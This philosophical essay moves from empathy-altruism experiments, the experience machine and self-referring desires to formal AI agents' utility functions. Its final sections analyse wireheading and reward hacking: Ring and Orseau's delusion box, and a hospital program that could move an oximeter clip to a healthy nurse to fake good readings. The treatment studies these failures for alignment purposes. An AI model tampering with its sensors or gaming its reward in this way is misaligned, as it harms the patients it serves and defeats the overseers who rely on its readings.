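Leaving the room may not end the unpleasantness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if you walked away from your mother when she was in terrible distress, you would still be troubled by it. If the high-empathy students expected to keep thinking about Elaine, taking the shocks was the only way to relieve their own distress, and an egoist would predict that they would take them. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easily people thought they could put the victim out of their minds. Empathy still went with helping when people believed this would be fairly easy.

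Helpers might instead be afraid of what others will think. To test this, Batson's group gave students notes from "Janet Arnold", a lonely first-year student who wanted a friend. They told some to read the notes objectively and others to imagine how Janet felt. Later the students had an unexpected chance to spend time with her. Some knew that the experimenter and Janet would both find out if they refused, while others were given sealed envelopes and anonymous forms so that nobody would find out. The students who had imagined Janet's feelings offered more time than the others in both conditions, so fear of disapproval can't have been the whole explanation.

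It is harder for people to escape their own conscience. The group's best attempt at allowing this was to give them an excuse for not helping. Students could volunteer to take another student's shocks, but only if they passed a qualifying test, and the researchers told some of them that most people failed it. Someone who only wanted a clear conscience could then volunteer, make little effort on the test and fail without blame. Low-empathy students performed worse when they believed the test was hard, while high-empathy students performed better, apparently because they were trying to qualify.

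Another study tested whether people who feel empathy want the satisfaction of being the one who helps. Students learned that they would have a chance to save someone from shocks without giving anything up. Some then found out that the threat had gone away by chance. If they had wanted the satisfaction of helping, this should have disappointed them. But among the high-empathy students, mood improved about as much when chance removed the threat as when they removed it themselves. It was lower only when the threat remained.

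That result is compatible with a subtler hedonism. Smith, Keating and Stotland proposed in 1989 that people help for the pleasure of sharing in the victim's relief, which they would enjoy just as much if someone else had helped. A hedonist would say much the same about the mother. To test this, researchers can let people help without ever learning the outcome, as in Derek Parfit's case of the stranger whose cure he never hears about. Batson's group did so in 1991 and found that high-empathy students didn't help any less when they expected no news.

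An egoist could easily explain away any one of these studies. By 1991 there were more than twenty, and Batson and Shaw report that the results consistently favoured the empathy-altruism hypothesis over whichever rival each experiment tested. Egoists can still account for all of these results, but only by proposing different selfish motives for different experiments.

### What the experiments leave open

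Batson eventually argued by elimination. He thought no known egoistic explanation, or combination of them, could account for the results, so he tentatively accepted the altruistic one. This argument depends on the list of egoistic explanations being complete, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that his omits some, such as fear of divine punishment. Many people believe in a God who sees everything and wants them to help those in need. They would expect God to know about a refusal even if sealed envelopes hid it from other people. The Janet Arnold experiment therefore doesn't rule out fear of punishment as their motive for helping.

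The more serious gap concerns motives that are neither selfish nor altruistic. Someone might help Elaine because they want to follow a rule of fairness or a community norm for its own sake. Batson acknowledged that psychologists had no clear evidence either way about whether people ultimately care about moral principles. Some help may come from habits that earlier rewards established, and not from desires at all. These possibilities don't support egoism, since none of them involves an ultimate desire for one's own good. But they make it harder to conclude that people want each other's good just because egoism is false.

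Robert Cialdini and colleagues argued in 1997 that people help because they feel a sense of oneness with the person in need. If the students felt that Elaine was in some way part of themselves, helping her might be an indirect way of helping themselves. The researchers measured oneness by asking people to choose among pairs of overlapping circles and to rate how far they would use the word "we" for themselves and the other person. Neither answer suggests that anyone confused themselves with the other person. A woman of thirty who saves for her old age is acting for herself, because she and the woman of seventy are the same person. Elaine is a different person from the students, however closely her questionnaire answers match theirs, and a student would have to be delusional to believe otherwise.

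Psychologists have also become more wary of small experiments, many of which have failed to replicate. In 2018, McAuliffe and colleagues ran a larger, preregistered experiment with 680 participants and again found that empathy makes people more likely to help. Egoists can accept this finding, though, and the evidence about people's motive for helping still comes mostly from the older, smaller studies.

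### Would evolution have made parents hedonists?

In *Unto Others* (1998), Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson instead asked which kind of motive natural selection would likely produce in a parent.

Evolution need not favour egoists, because "altruism" in biology means something different from an altruistic motive. Biologists call behaviour altruistic if it reduces an organism's own fitness, roughly the number of its descendants, and increases another's. Even an organism without a mind can be altruistic in this sense. A parent who looks after her own young usually increases her fitness, so her care isn't biologically altruistic, but she might still want her child's welfare for its own sake. We can't tell her motive from her behaviour alone. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a mother bear risks her life to protect her cubs, which benefits them whether or not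 she acts for their sake.

Sober and Wilson compare two ways to build a parent who helps her child when the child is in trouble. A purely hedonistic parent has to notice the trouble, feel distress at it, and help because she believes that helping will make her feel better. A parent with an ultimate desire for the child's welfare helps because of that desire once she notices the trouble. The hedonistic design has an extra step, and it fails whenever the distress doesn't come or the parent finds an easier way to relieve it. A parent with both motives would do best. If each motive works nine times out of ten once she has noticed the trouble, and they fail independently, adding the second motive to the hedonistic one raises her chance of helping from 90 to 99 percent.

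Those numbers are only an illustration, and two motives in the same brain probably wouldn't fail independently. A tired or drunk parent may lose both at once. But Sober and Wilson need only some improvement in reliability, provided it requires little new machinery. They argue that a desire about how the child is doing requires none, because a hedonistic parent must already be able to have desires and to form beliefs about the child's welfare.

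The philosopher Stephen Stich objected in 2007 that the hedonistic design may be more reliable than its critics suppose. Parents could have evolved a conviction that only helping their child will relieve this kind of distress, and experience and argument might hardly weaken it. Distress would then seldom fail to make them help. Pain evolved to make people pull their hands out of fires, and it works well. Without some measure of how often distress fails to make parents help, it is hard to say how much advantage an altruistic desire would have had. The evolutionary argument makes it unsurprising if parents have such desires, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment that shows someone acting on one.

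People also learn desires, often through reward. A child whose parents praise her for sharing may come to want other children to be happy. The praise explains how she acquired this desire, but what she wants is still their happiness, even though egoists sometimes take such an origin to show that a generous desire is selfish underneath. The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz would say that the desire's origin gives it a "taint" of egoism, but they still count it as a form of altruism.

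Very young children help without any obvious reward. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that 18-month-olds would cross a room, unprompted, to pick up a clothespin an adult had dropped. In later work, children helped even when it meant leaving a new toy, and there is some evidence that rewarding them made them less inclined to help afterwards. The children may have been praised for helping at home, so these studies control for selfish motives much less carefully than Batson's do.

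### The experience machine

The best-known challenge to the idea that people want only pleasant experiences is Robert Nozick's thought experiment in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), in which a machine can give you any experiences you like. You would think you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you were floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in for life, because they want to actually do things and be a certain kind of person, as well as have the experience of it.

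He added that other people could plug in too, so nobody would need to stay outside to look after them. This addition makes the case a cleaner test of hedonism, but it also removes concern for others as a reason to refuse. Someone who still refuses may want real achievements of her own, which would count against hedonism but wouldn't show that she wants anything for anyone else's sake.

Refusal could also come from status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever situation one is already in. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the scenario. He asked students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a simulation, and that they could either stay connected or leave. When he told them that in reality they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87 percent chose to stay. When he told them nothing about their real lives, or said that they were rich artists living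 in Monaco, only about half wanted to leave. If a strong preference for reality explained the usual refusals, many more should have chosen to leave. However, leaving would also have meant giving up everyone they had ever known, and a person might stay for that reason rather than from status quo bias.

Dan Weijers (2014) tried to design a choice in which neither option was the status quo. In his survey, 84 percent of students who read a version of Nozick's story chose reality. Other students read about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in the real world, and who now had to choose one for good. When asked what would be best for him, 55 percent chose the machine. This is a large shift, but the status quo was not the only thing that changed. The second group was judging what was best for a stranger, and people may think pleasure is best for him and still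 want something else for themselves.

The machine itself puts some people off. In a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, 29 percent of participants were willing to use Nozick's machine, but 53 percent would take a pill that gave them similarly pleasant experiences. When the pill instead improved their abilities and left them in touch with the real world, 89 percent would take it.

Together, the surveys undermine Nozick's assumption that nearly everyone would turn down a life of simulated pleasure because it isn't real, but they give little support to hedonism. In the stranger's case, where the status quo favoured neither option, 45 percent chose the less pleasant life. In Hindriks and Douven's study, many more people accepted the pill that kept them in touch with reality than the one that didn't. A hedonist who thinks that *everyone* ultimately wants only pleasure has to explain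 these choices. The usual explanation is that people find the thought of living in an illusion unpleasant, and refuse in order to get rid of that thought. But an unpleasant thought can cause people to choose something without relief being their aim, much as the pleasant idea of a glass of port can cause a desire for port. And if relief were their aim, plugging in would also provide it, since people in the machine don't know they are there.

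Yudkowsky argues similarly in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007). A futurist had told him that pills would one day simulate the joy of scientific discovery, and would be so much more fun than doing science that nobody would bother with the real thing. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would therefore make sure never to take one. He thinks a discovery has its full value only if someone both really makes it and enjoys making it, and he can't reduce his values to happiness or any other single thing. The pill is a simpler case than Nozick's machine because it doesn't involve a tank or abandoning one's friends. But Yudkowsky is one person predicting his own behaviour, and people's predictions that they would resist very enjoyable drugs deserve some scepticism.

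### Wanting another person's good

The experience machine and the joy pill at most show that people want something besides pleasure. Batson's experiments are fairly good evidence that people want someone else's good, and Sober and Wilson's argument about parents adds some support. For each selfish benefit of helping that researchers could think of, they gave people who felt empathy for a stranger an easier way to get it, and most of those people still helped. An ultimate desire for the stranger's welfare explains this more simply than a series of different selfish motives does, though a desire to follow some rule about helping is also a plausible explanation.

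Nothing about wants in general rules out that explanation. The mother may have learned to care about her son partly because caring for him was rewarding, and she probably also wants to stop worrying, but she can still want him to be well for his own sake. Egoists have to say that neither she nor any other parent has such a want, and they no longer have a good argument for that.

A person can want someone else's good without wanting it strongly. The students who felt for the person receiving shocks but left when they learned how painful the shocks were may really have wanted the shocks to stop, but less than they wanted to avoid the pain.

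## Goals that mention the one who has them

A goal can mention the person who has it without mentioning that person's mental states. The mother wants her son to recover, and she may also want to be the one who nurses him back to health. Neither goal mentions her beliefs or feelings, since only a real recovery would fulfil either one. The second goal is still partly about her, because a recovery under someone else's care wouldn't fulfil it.

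### Five goals for one child

Suppose five mothers each have a son with pneumonia, and each has exactly one goal. Their goals sound alike, but different events would fulfil them, and the mothers would make different sacrifices.

| Goal | What would fulfil it | What the holder would give up for it |
|---|---|---|
| The child is well | The boy recovers, whoever treats him and whoever his mother is | Her part in his care, any news of him, her life |
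| My child is well | The child who is hers recovers | Much the same, but also this boy's recovery if he proved not to be hers |
| I make the child well | The boy recovers because of something she does | Some of his chance of recovering |
| I believe the child is well | She comes to believe that he has recovered, rightly or wrongly | His recovery |
| I feel glad about the child | She has a glad feeling about him | His recovery, and her belief in it |

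"My child is well" and "I make the child well" mention the holder but none of her mental states.

When a mother wants "my son" to recover, the word "my" may only identify the boy, as "the boy in bed six" would, or it may be part of what she wants. Suppose she learned that the maternity ward had swapped her baby with another. If "my" only identified the boy, she would still want this boy to recover. If she wanted whichever child is hers to recover, her concern would shift to the other boy. Most real mothers would presumably end up worrying about both.

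A mother who wants to be the one who makes her sick son well can leave him worse off. Suppose he has a 90 percent chance of recovery with a specialist, but only 60 percent if she nurses him herself. If her one goal is that she make him well, she keeps him at home. Her goal would also not be met if he got better by himself overnight.

A mother who wants to believe that her son is well would take a drug that gave her that belief. If she wants to feel glad about him, she doesn't need the belief. A drug that cheered her up whenever she thought of him would be enough, even if she knew he was dying.

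In *Problems of the Self*, the philosopher Bernard Williams describes a harsher choice than the belief drug. In the boy's case, a manipulator offers his mother either a future in which he recovers but she soon comes to believe that he hasn't, or one in which he doesn't recover but she believes that he has. If all she wants is that he be well, she chooses the first, even though she will grieve over a healthy son. Williams thinks a choice like this could be something of a test for altruism. But if the treatment would be her own work, the choice wouldn't distinguish her from a mother who wants to make the child well herself. To tell the two apart, someone has to offer her a better nurse and see whether she lets the nurse take over.

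### Desires with "I" in them

In "Egoism and Altruism", Williams describes an egoist as someone who wants things only for himself. To make this precise, he rewrites every want in the form "I want that p", where p is the wanted state of affairs. If stating p requires the word "I", or a related word such as "my", he calls the want an *I-desire*, and otherwise a *non-I desire*. "I want that I recover" expresses an I-desire, and "I want that he recover" a non-I desire. The "I" in "I want" doesn't count, because it only indicates who has the want.

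The wording of a want doesn't always show what someone ultimately wants. A man may want Smith to pay some money into the bank only because he wants the money himself, so his non-I desire depends on an I-desire. An I-desire can also depend on a non-I desire, as when someone wants to help a neighbour only because he wants the neighbour to be helped. Williams tests a want to help by supposing that the person can't do the helping. If he then loses all interest in the matter, he had a "through-and-through I-desire", but if he hopes someone else will step in, his want to help depended on a non-I desire.

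Williams answers two arguments that non-I desires are impossible. The first is that anybody who wants something must also want to know about it. Against this, he imagines an old rationalist whose daughter wants to be a nun. The father wants her to have what she wants but can't bear the thought of her being a nun, so he wants her to become one without his knowing. The second argument is that people can't distinguish something being true from their believing it, and so can't want one rather than the other. This is true at most of the present. If someone asks the mother whether her son will be well next month, and whether she will then believe that he is well, she can give different answers.

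Non-I desires don't have to be for anyone's good. Williams's examples include wanting a sideboard kept polished and wanting a chimpanzees' tea party held in a cathedral after one's death. Nor does an I-desire have to involve any experience. Herostratus burned down the temple of Artemis at Ephesus to win a place in history, which he didn't need to be alive to have. Williams sets such desires aside as peculiar because they require only that people mention the holder, but they show that a goal can be about oneself without being about one's own mind.

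He also offers a test for non-I desires. A man who wants Mary to be looked after will prefer a world where somebody looks after her to one where nobody does, even if he exists in neither and the two are otherwise as alike as possible. If he only wanted to look after Mary himself, he would have no reason to prefer either.

### Why no description can replace "I"

John Perry (1979) argues in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* that no name or description, however long, can replace "I". He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was the shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and straightened the sack in his own cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

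Suppose we replace "I" with "John Perry". The belief that John Perry is making a mess explains why he stopped only if he also believed that he was John Perry, and that belief has an "I" in it again. A description such as "the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi" has the same problem, and it might not even fit him. He could have shaved and gone to a different supermarket, forgotten both, and still been right that he was making a mess. Pointing doesn't help either, because if he had seen himself in a mirror without recognizing himself and thought "*he* is making a mess", he would have been thinking of the right man but would have sped up to catch him.

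Someone could have Perry's problem even if he knew every fact about the world. David Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who know everything true of their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is, and he could not learn it from any further description of the world. Lewis makes the same point about wants. Suppose both gods like their world exactly as it is, and neither cares which god he is. If one of them came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would have a new want without wanting the world to be any different.

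Someone could reply that there are two possible worlds, which differ only in that the gods have swapped places, and that a god who doesn't know which god he is doesn't know which world is his. Lewis answers that even if the god knew which world was his, he still wouldn't know which mountain he lived on, because that world contains both. Some philosophers still doubt that "I" is special, but Perry (2020) argues in *Revisiting the Essential Indexical* that many of the criticisms rest on confusions.

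Perry's argument is about beliefs, and it doesn't follow that every goal has an "I" in it. But acting on a goal takes beliefs about oneself, even when the goal doesn't mention oneself. In the supermarket, Perry may have wanted only that the mess stop, which is a non-I desire. To act on it, he had to work out that he was the person who could stop it. Likewise, a mother who wants only that her son be well must know which of the people at the bedside she is before she can do anything for him.

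### Worlds with someone marked in them

Lewis took a device for describing such wants from the philosopher W. V. Quine. A cat with a dog behind it wants to get onto a roof. Its want can't just be for a world in which a cat like it is on a roof, because the same world may contain another such cat in the dog's jaws. That world would then be both what the cat wants and what it fears. Quine suggested marking a point inside one of the cats, though he didn't adopt this idea in the end. In the version Lewis prefers, a *centred world* is a pair (w, i), where w is a complete possible world and i is one of its inhabitants.

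An ordinary utility function over worlds, U(w), gives each world one number. A utility function over centred worlds, U(w, i), can give the same world different numbers depending on who i is. In each of the mothers' goals, U is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't:

- "The child is well": the child is well in w.
- "My child is well": i's child is well in w.
- "I make the child well": i makes the child well in w.
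- "I believe the child is well": i believes in w that the child is well.
- "I feel glad about the child": i feels glad in w about the child.

Only "the child is well" has a condition that does not contain i, so a function over plain worlds can represent it. Such a function is the special case in which U(w, i) = U(w, j) for any two inhabitants i and j of the same world w.

According to Lewis, very little else in decision theory has to change. The agent's probabilities now also cover who it might be, and expected utility becomes

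EU(a) = Σ P(w, i | a) × U(w, i).

One example is Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library. He knows that there are two lost amnesiacs, one in the main library at Stanford and one in the Widener library. The way out is downstairs at Stanford and upstairs at Widener, so if both go downstairs, only the one at Stanford gets out. A utility function over worlds has to give that world a single number, but Lingens cares a great deal about which of the two he is. If he thinks it 70 percent likely that he is at Stanford, and getting out is worth 1 to him while staying lost is worth 0, then going down has an expected utility of 0.7 and going up has an expected utility of 0.3.

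Lewis treats every want this way, even wants that don't mention the holder. On his account, wanting Mary to be looked after is wanting to inhabit a world in which somebody looks after her. Turner objects in *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* that some attitudes ought to fit worlds in which the holder doesn't exist. Williams's man prefers a world without him in which Mary has help, but he can't want to inhabit it, and U(w, i) has no value where there is no i. A function over plain worlds therefore suits his want better. The difference seldom affects a choice, because a mother who dies tonight still inhabits the world whose future she cares about. For wants that do mention the holder, Robert Stalnaker, who developed the best-known account based on plain worlds, has since accepted a modified version of Lewis's device, as Ninan reports in *Self-Location and Other-Location*.

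### Common aims and separate aims

Moral philosophers draw a related distinction. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, calls a theory *agent-neutral* if it gives everyone common aims, and *agent-relative* if it gives different people different aims. "There is less coercion" is a common aim. "I don't coerce anyone" is a separate aim for each person, since Ann's is about Ann's conduct and Bill's is about Bill's. If Ann could prevent two acts of coercion by coercing somebody herself, doing so would serve the common aim but violate her separate aim.

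According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, Thomas Nagel used "objective" and "subjective" for a version of this distinction before adopting Parfit's terms. The change helped, because "subjective" suggests something in the mind, but Ann's aim is about what she does to other people.

Family duties work in the same way. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* explains that if I must care for my family and you for yours, we have distinct aims. An agent-neutral theory that values parental care would instead give everyone the common aim of promoting it. A mother with that aim might neglect her own son to persuade two careless fathers to look after their children. Parfit's character Clare, by contrast, benefits her child because she loves him, even though she could give a stranger much greater benefits and may believe that her choice makes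 the outcome worse.

Parfit (1979) argues in *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?* that agent-relative aims can defeat themselves when everyone pursues them. Suppose two mothers each have a medicine that would do the other's son twice as much good as her own. Each boy gets two units of benefit if the mothers treat each other's sons, but only one if each mother treats her own. Both mothers therefore achieve the aim "my child is well" better by treating each other's sons than by each acting on that aim directly.

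*Skorupski and Broome on the Agent Neutral Relative Distinction* points out that philosophers use "agent-neutral" and "agent-relative" in very different ways. It also denies that agent-relativity can justify prohibitions such as the one on coercion. This matters less for writing down a goal than for defending a moral theory. In Parfit's sense of the terms, the only question is whether two agents with the same instruction have the same aim.

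### Two copies of one program

Suppose the hospital runs exact copies of its treatment program on machines A and B. The boy has got worse and will die without treatment. If one machine treats him, he has a 90 percent chance of recovering. If both do, their drugs interfere and his chance drops to 40 percent, with each machine equally likely to be the one that cures him.

| | Chance that the child is well | Chance that A is the one who helps | Chance that B is the one who helps |
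|---|---|---|---|
| Only A treats him | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Only B treats him | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both treat him | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Neither treats him | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If both copies have the goal "the child is well", they rank these four outcomes in the same order. Because they reason alike, they might still both treat him by accident, but any rule that breaks the tie, such as "A acts and B waits", suits them both. Once they have observed different things, they may disagree about which drug is better, but they can reduce this difference in belief by sharing what they know.

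If both copies instead have the goal "I am the one who helps", their code is still identical, but A's goal requires that A help and B's requires that B help. Under the rule "A acts and B waits", B has no chance of achieving its goal. Breaking the rule gives B a chance of 0.2, so B treats the boy too, and his chance of recovery falls from 0.9 to 0.4.

The conflict begins when the copies find out which is which. Before that, each has an even chance of being A, so the rule is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45 to each of them, compared with 0.2 if both act. Both would choose the rule, but B would have a reason to break it once it learned it was B.

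Perry and Lewis would disagree about whether these copies want the same thing. Both discuss Heimson, a madman who believes he is David Hume. Suppose his head matches Hume's in every way that bears on the belief. Lewis holds that the two men believe the same thing, and that Hume is right and Heimson wrong. Perry, as Lewis reports him, allows that they believe alike in one sense, but holds that what Hume believes is true and what Heimson believes is false. Applied to goals, Lewis's view is that both copies want to be the one who helps, and Perry's is that A wants one state of affairs and B another. On either view, different outcomes would fulfil the two goals. Two agents can therefore match exactly in the inner state that makes up having a goal, while their goals refer to different things.

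A goal that mentions its holder doesn't always cause a conflict. Two copies with the goal "my patient is well" want the same thing if they have the same patient, but they conflict if they have different patients who both need the hospital's only ventilator.

### Taking out the inner state and taking out the "I"

A designer might start with the goal "my stored reading stays above 95 percent". If the designer removes the internal state, the goal could become "I make the boy well", where "I" still refers to the program. If the designer removes the program too, the goal becomes "the boy is well".

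A goal can also drop the "I" and still refer to an internal state, so removing the two are separate steps. "The reading stored on machine A stays above 95 percent" needs only a utility function over plain worlds, and every copy of the program would have the same goal. The copy on machine B would work to keep A's reading up. But the goal is still about a number in a machine, and for the copy on A that number is in its own memory.

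When a goal expresses a duty, a designer may want it to mention the agent but not the agent's internal states. Suppose the program could lie to the mother once and thereby stop two nurses from each telling her a lie. It would lie to her if its goal were "people tell fewer lies", but not if its goal were "I tell no lies". The second goal mentions the program but is about what it tells people. A goal about its internal state, such as "I believe that I have told no lies", would be much worse, because the program could fulfil it by erasing its memory of lying.

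Even a program with the goal "I tell no lies" may lie if its utility function counts its own lies over its whole lifetime, because one lie today could prevent two next week. To rule this out, the designer has to specify a time as well as an individual, so that the goal at each moment is "I do not lie now". Perry thinks that "now" is as hard to replace as "I". His example is a professor who knows all morning that a meeting starts at noon, but gets up only when he comes to believe that it is starting now.

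If the program has promised to ring the mother by six, its duty is to keep its own promise, not to increase the number of promises that people keep. If the hospital then copies the program at five, the original and the copy both have a record of promising, and "I keep my promises" doesn't settle whether both should ring her or only the original. The designer has to decide which later programs count as the one that made the promise.

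## What a formal agent's value function measures

The goal "the boy is well" refers neither to the treatment program nor to anything in its memory. But the program can't apply a utility function to the boy himself, so its designer has to decide what data the function takes as input. The main candidates are a reward signal, the record of the program's observations, and the program's own model of the world. All three can lead to much the same behaviour while the program can't interfere with its sensors, but the choice matters a great deal once it can.

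### Three inputs

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined, maximises reward. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate, and gives an environment more weight the shorter the program that simulates it (a program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^−ℓ). It drops the environments that conflict with what has happened so far, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward in the rest. No real computer could do this, but the definition lets researchers reason exactly about what an ideal reward-maximiser would do. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the full formula, which nests each future choice inside the one before it. For a single choice, the value of an action a is

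V(a) = Σ P(r₁, …, rₘ | a) × (r₁ + … + rₘ)

where r₁ to rₘ are the rewards that follow. The boy doesn't appear in this formula. If the hospital gives hourly rewards for good oxygen readings, AIXI will do whatever it expects to bring in the most of them.

Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that an agent should instead apply a utility function to its whole history of interaction with the world. A history h lists the agent's actions and observations in order, and

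V(a) = Σ P(h | a) × U(h).

The designer decides which histories score well, so nobody has to send the agent rewards. AIXI is the special case in which U adds up the rewards in h. The essay *a utility maximizing varient of aixi* argues that AIXI can only optimise the input it receives, not parts of the world it can't observe, and describes a variant with a utility function over the whole sequence of actions and observations. Whether this wider input helps depends on U. If U scores only the oxygen readings in h, the agent still aims for good readings.

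Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, adds a step. His agent first uses its history to infer a model q of how its environment works, and then computes utility from the states of that model:

U(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

Here z is one possible sequence of the model's internal states, which can include things the agent never observes directly. Suppose u is 1 if the boy's lungs are clear in z and 0 if they aren't. U(h) is then the probability that his lungs are clear, given all the program's actions and observations. Hibbard took the idea from his own experience. While he was writing, he couldn't see or hear his dogs, so he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged them reasonably happy. He had no current observation of the dogs, so he based that judgement on his model of the house.

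### The delusion box

Wireheading is named after experiments by James Olds and Peter Milner in 1954, in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected their food. For artificial agents, *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines it as manipulating the measurement of reward instead of pursuing what the reward was for. On this definition, it is one kind of reward hacking, which means exploiting any flaw in how a designer has set up a reward. A robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles would be wireheading if it taped over its obstacle sensor. If it learned to drive in circles instead, it would be reward hacking but not wireheading, because its sensors would still be accurate.

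Ring and Orseau formalized the problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). Their *delusion box* is any mechanism that lets an agent change its observations before they reach it. The world produces an observation oᵉ, the box applies a function d to it, and the agent receives o = d(oᵉ). At every step the agent chooses both an ordinary action and d, which initially leaves observations unchanged. For the hospital program, the box could be the ability to move the clip to another finger or to edit the file where the readings arrive.

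Ring and Orseau consider four agents that differ in what gives them utility.

| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising | The reward contained in its observations | Sets the reward to 1, the maximum, for good |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that pass a fixed test, the sooner the better | Shows itself the shortest sequence that passes |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Shows itself something easy to predict |
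| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out as many possible environments as it can | Does not use it consistently |

They work out how confident the reward-maximising agent has to be that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let r be the average reward it expects to earn honestly, on a scale from 0 to 1.

- If it tries to use the box, its expected reward is at least P × 1. A real box gives it 1, and if there is no box it can't get less than 0.
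- If it doesn't try, its expected reward is at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1. It earns r if there is a box it isn't using, and can't earn more than 1 if there is no box.

The agent is therefore sure to prefer the box once P is greater than Pr + 1 − P, which rearranges to

P > 1 / (2 − r).

For r = 0.8, the threshold is 1/1.2, or about 0.83. If honest work earns the agent only 0.5, the threshold falls to about 0.67, and if it earns 0.95, the threshold rises to about 0.95.

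These bounds assume the worst about the box and the best about honest work, so an agent may well switch earlier. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 whether or not there is a box. If an agent that looks for a nonexistent box earns nothing, it will switch once P is above 0.8. If it still earns 0.8, it will look at any P above 0. Hibbard points out that the agent can also raise P by exploring, so if the box is real, a high threshold won't prevent the switch for long.

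The goal-seeking agent's utility halves with every step of delay. If passing its test would take four steps in the real world and one with the box, it compares P × 1/2 with 1/16 and prefers the box once P is above 1/8. The prediction-seeking agent uses the box because it can predict a constant signal perfectly, while a real environment keeps producing observations it didn't predict. Both agents replace their observations, so they can no longer see the real environment. The reward-maximising agent needs to falsify only its reward, so it can still observe everything else.

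The knowledge-seeking agent seeks surprising observations, but the box shows only what the agent has programmed it to show, so using it teaches the agent nothing about the world. Ring and Orseau argue this for an idealised version that plans with full knowledge of its environment, and they expect a learning version to behave similarly. They conclude that the other three agents are interested only in "some inner value". But the knowledge-seeking agent's utility also concerns the agent itself, since it depends on how far its observations have narrowed down its hypotheses. It would study the boy's pneumonia whether or not that helped him. An agent can therefore reject self-delusion without having a goal about anyone's health.

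Ring and Orseau argue for these results but don't claim to have proved them all. They also assume that the agent gives up nothing by using the box and has explored enough to believe in it. A real sensor might be guarded or hard to reach, and then the agent would have to weigh the extra reward against what it would give up and risk to get at the sensor.

### Scoring the patient instead of the readings

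Hibbard's agent works in two steps. In the first, it looks for the model that best explains its history, which is the q that maximises

P(h | q) × 2^−|q|

where |q| is the length of the model. A good model makes the agent's observations likely without being needlessly long. During a training period, the hospital program might try things out and learn that the reading follows the boy's blood oxygen when the clip is on his finger and a nurse's when it is on hers. Its model then contains both the boy's lungs and the position of the clip. In the second step, it computes utility from the lungs in the model.

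Suppose there is a 50% chance that the boy's drug is working. If it is, he recovers if the program continues it and dies if the program switches to another drug. If it isn't working, he recovers only if the program switches. A good reading has a probability of 0.9 if the drug is working and 0.2 if it isn't. The program can leave the clip where it is or move it to a healthy nurse whose reading is always good.

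| | Chance of a good reading | Chance that the boy recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the clip on the boy | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Move the clip to the nurse | 1 | 0.5 |

With the clip on the boy, the program continues the drug after a good reading and switches after a bad one. This is the right choice 90 percent of the time if the drug is working and 80 percent of the time if it isn't, an average of 85 percent. With the clip on the nurse, the program has to guess. A program that values good readings moves the clip to the nurse anyway. One that values the boy's recovery leaves it on him, because its model predicts that moving it would improve the readings without helping his lungs, and would remove information the program needs to treat him.

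*Stable Pointers to Value II* gives a similar example, in which engineers teach a system to build bridges by training a classifier to recognise successful bridge-building. If the classifier's input is camera images, the system can satisfy it by playing a video of bridge-building in front of the camera. If the input is instead the state of the system's model of the world, the video may not work, because the model contains a screen, not a bridge.

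Hibbard works through two small artificial worlds. The first has three on-off variables. The agent sees two of them and gets utility for matching the third, which it has to infer. The variables follow a fixed pattern that has a 1 percent chance of breaking at each step. An agent that overwrote its own observations would miss these breaks and gradually lose track of the hidden variable. In the second world, a variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. An agent that watches the variable can predict it correctly on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, so it averages 0.875. An agent that overwrites its observations averages 0.5, which is no better than chance. In both worlds, the agent therefore leaves off its delusion box, which would let it overwrite what it observes.

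Hibbard acknowledges that these examples are not a proof about agents in general. The argument also relies on the agent needing fresh information. In a perfectly predictable world, an agent that had learned an accurate model could work out everything without looking, so it would neither lose nor gain anything by deluding itself. The same is true in the hospital if no remaining decision can affect the boy, since his chances are then the same wherever the clip is. Basing utility on the model removes the agent's reason to tamper, but it gives the agent a reason not to tamper only while it has a use for the readings.

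A utility function defined over states of the world can still favour tampering with the reward sensor, because the sensor is part of the world. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) give the example of an agent whose utility is whatever its reward sensor reports, and which therefore wants the sensor stuck at the maximum. To exclude such cases, they divide the state into an inner state and whatever distorts the signal. If utility depends only on the inner state, the agent gains nothing from distorting the signal. If the distortion can change utility by at most ε, the agent can gain at most ε.

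Suppose a program gives a weight of 0.95 to the boy's recovery and 0.05 to a good reading. In the example above, moving the clip would add about 0.02 (0.45 × 0.05) for the better reading and subtract about 0.33 (0.35 × 0.95) for the boy's worse chances. The program therefore leaves the clip alone, but it would move the clip if the readings hardly mattered for his treatment.

### Whether everything is a function of the input

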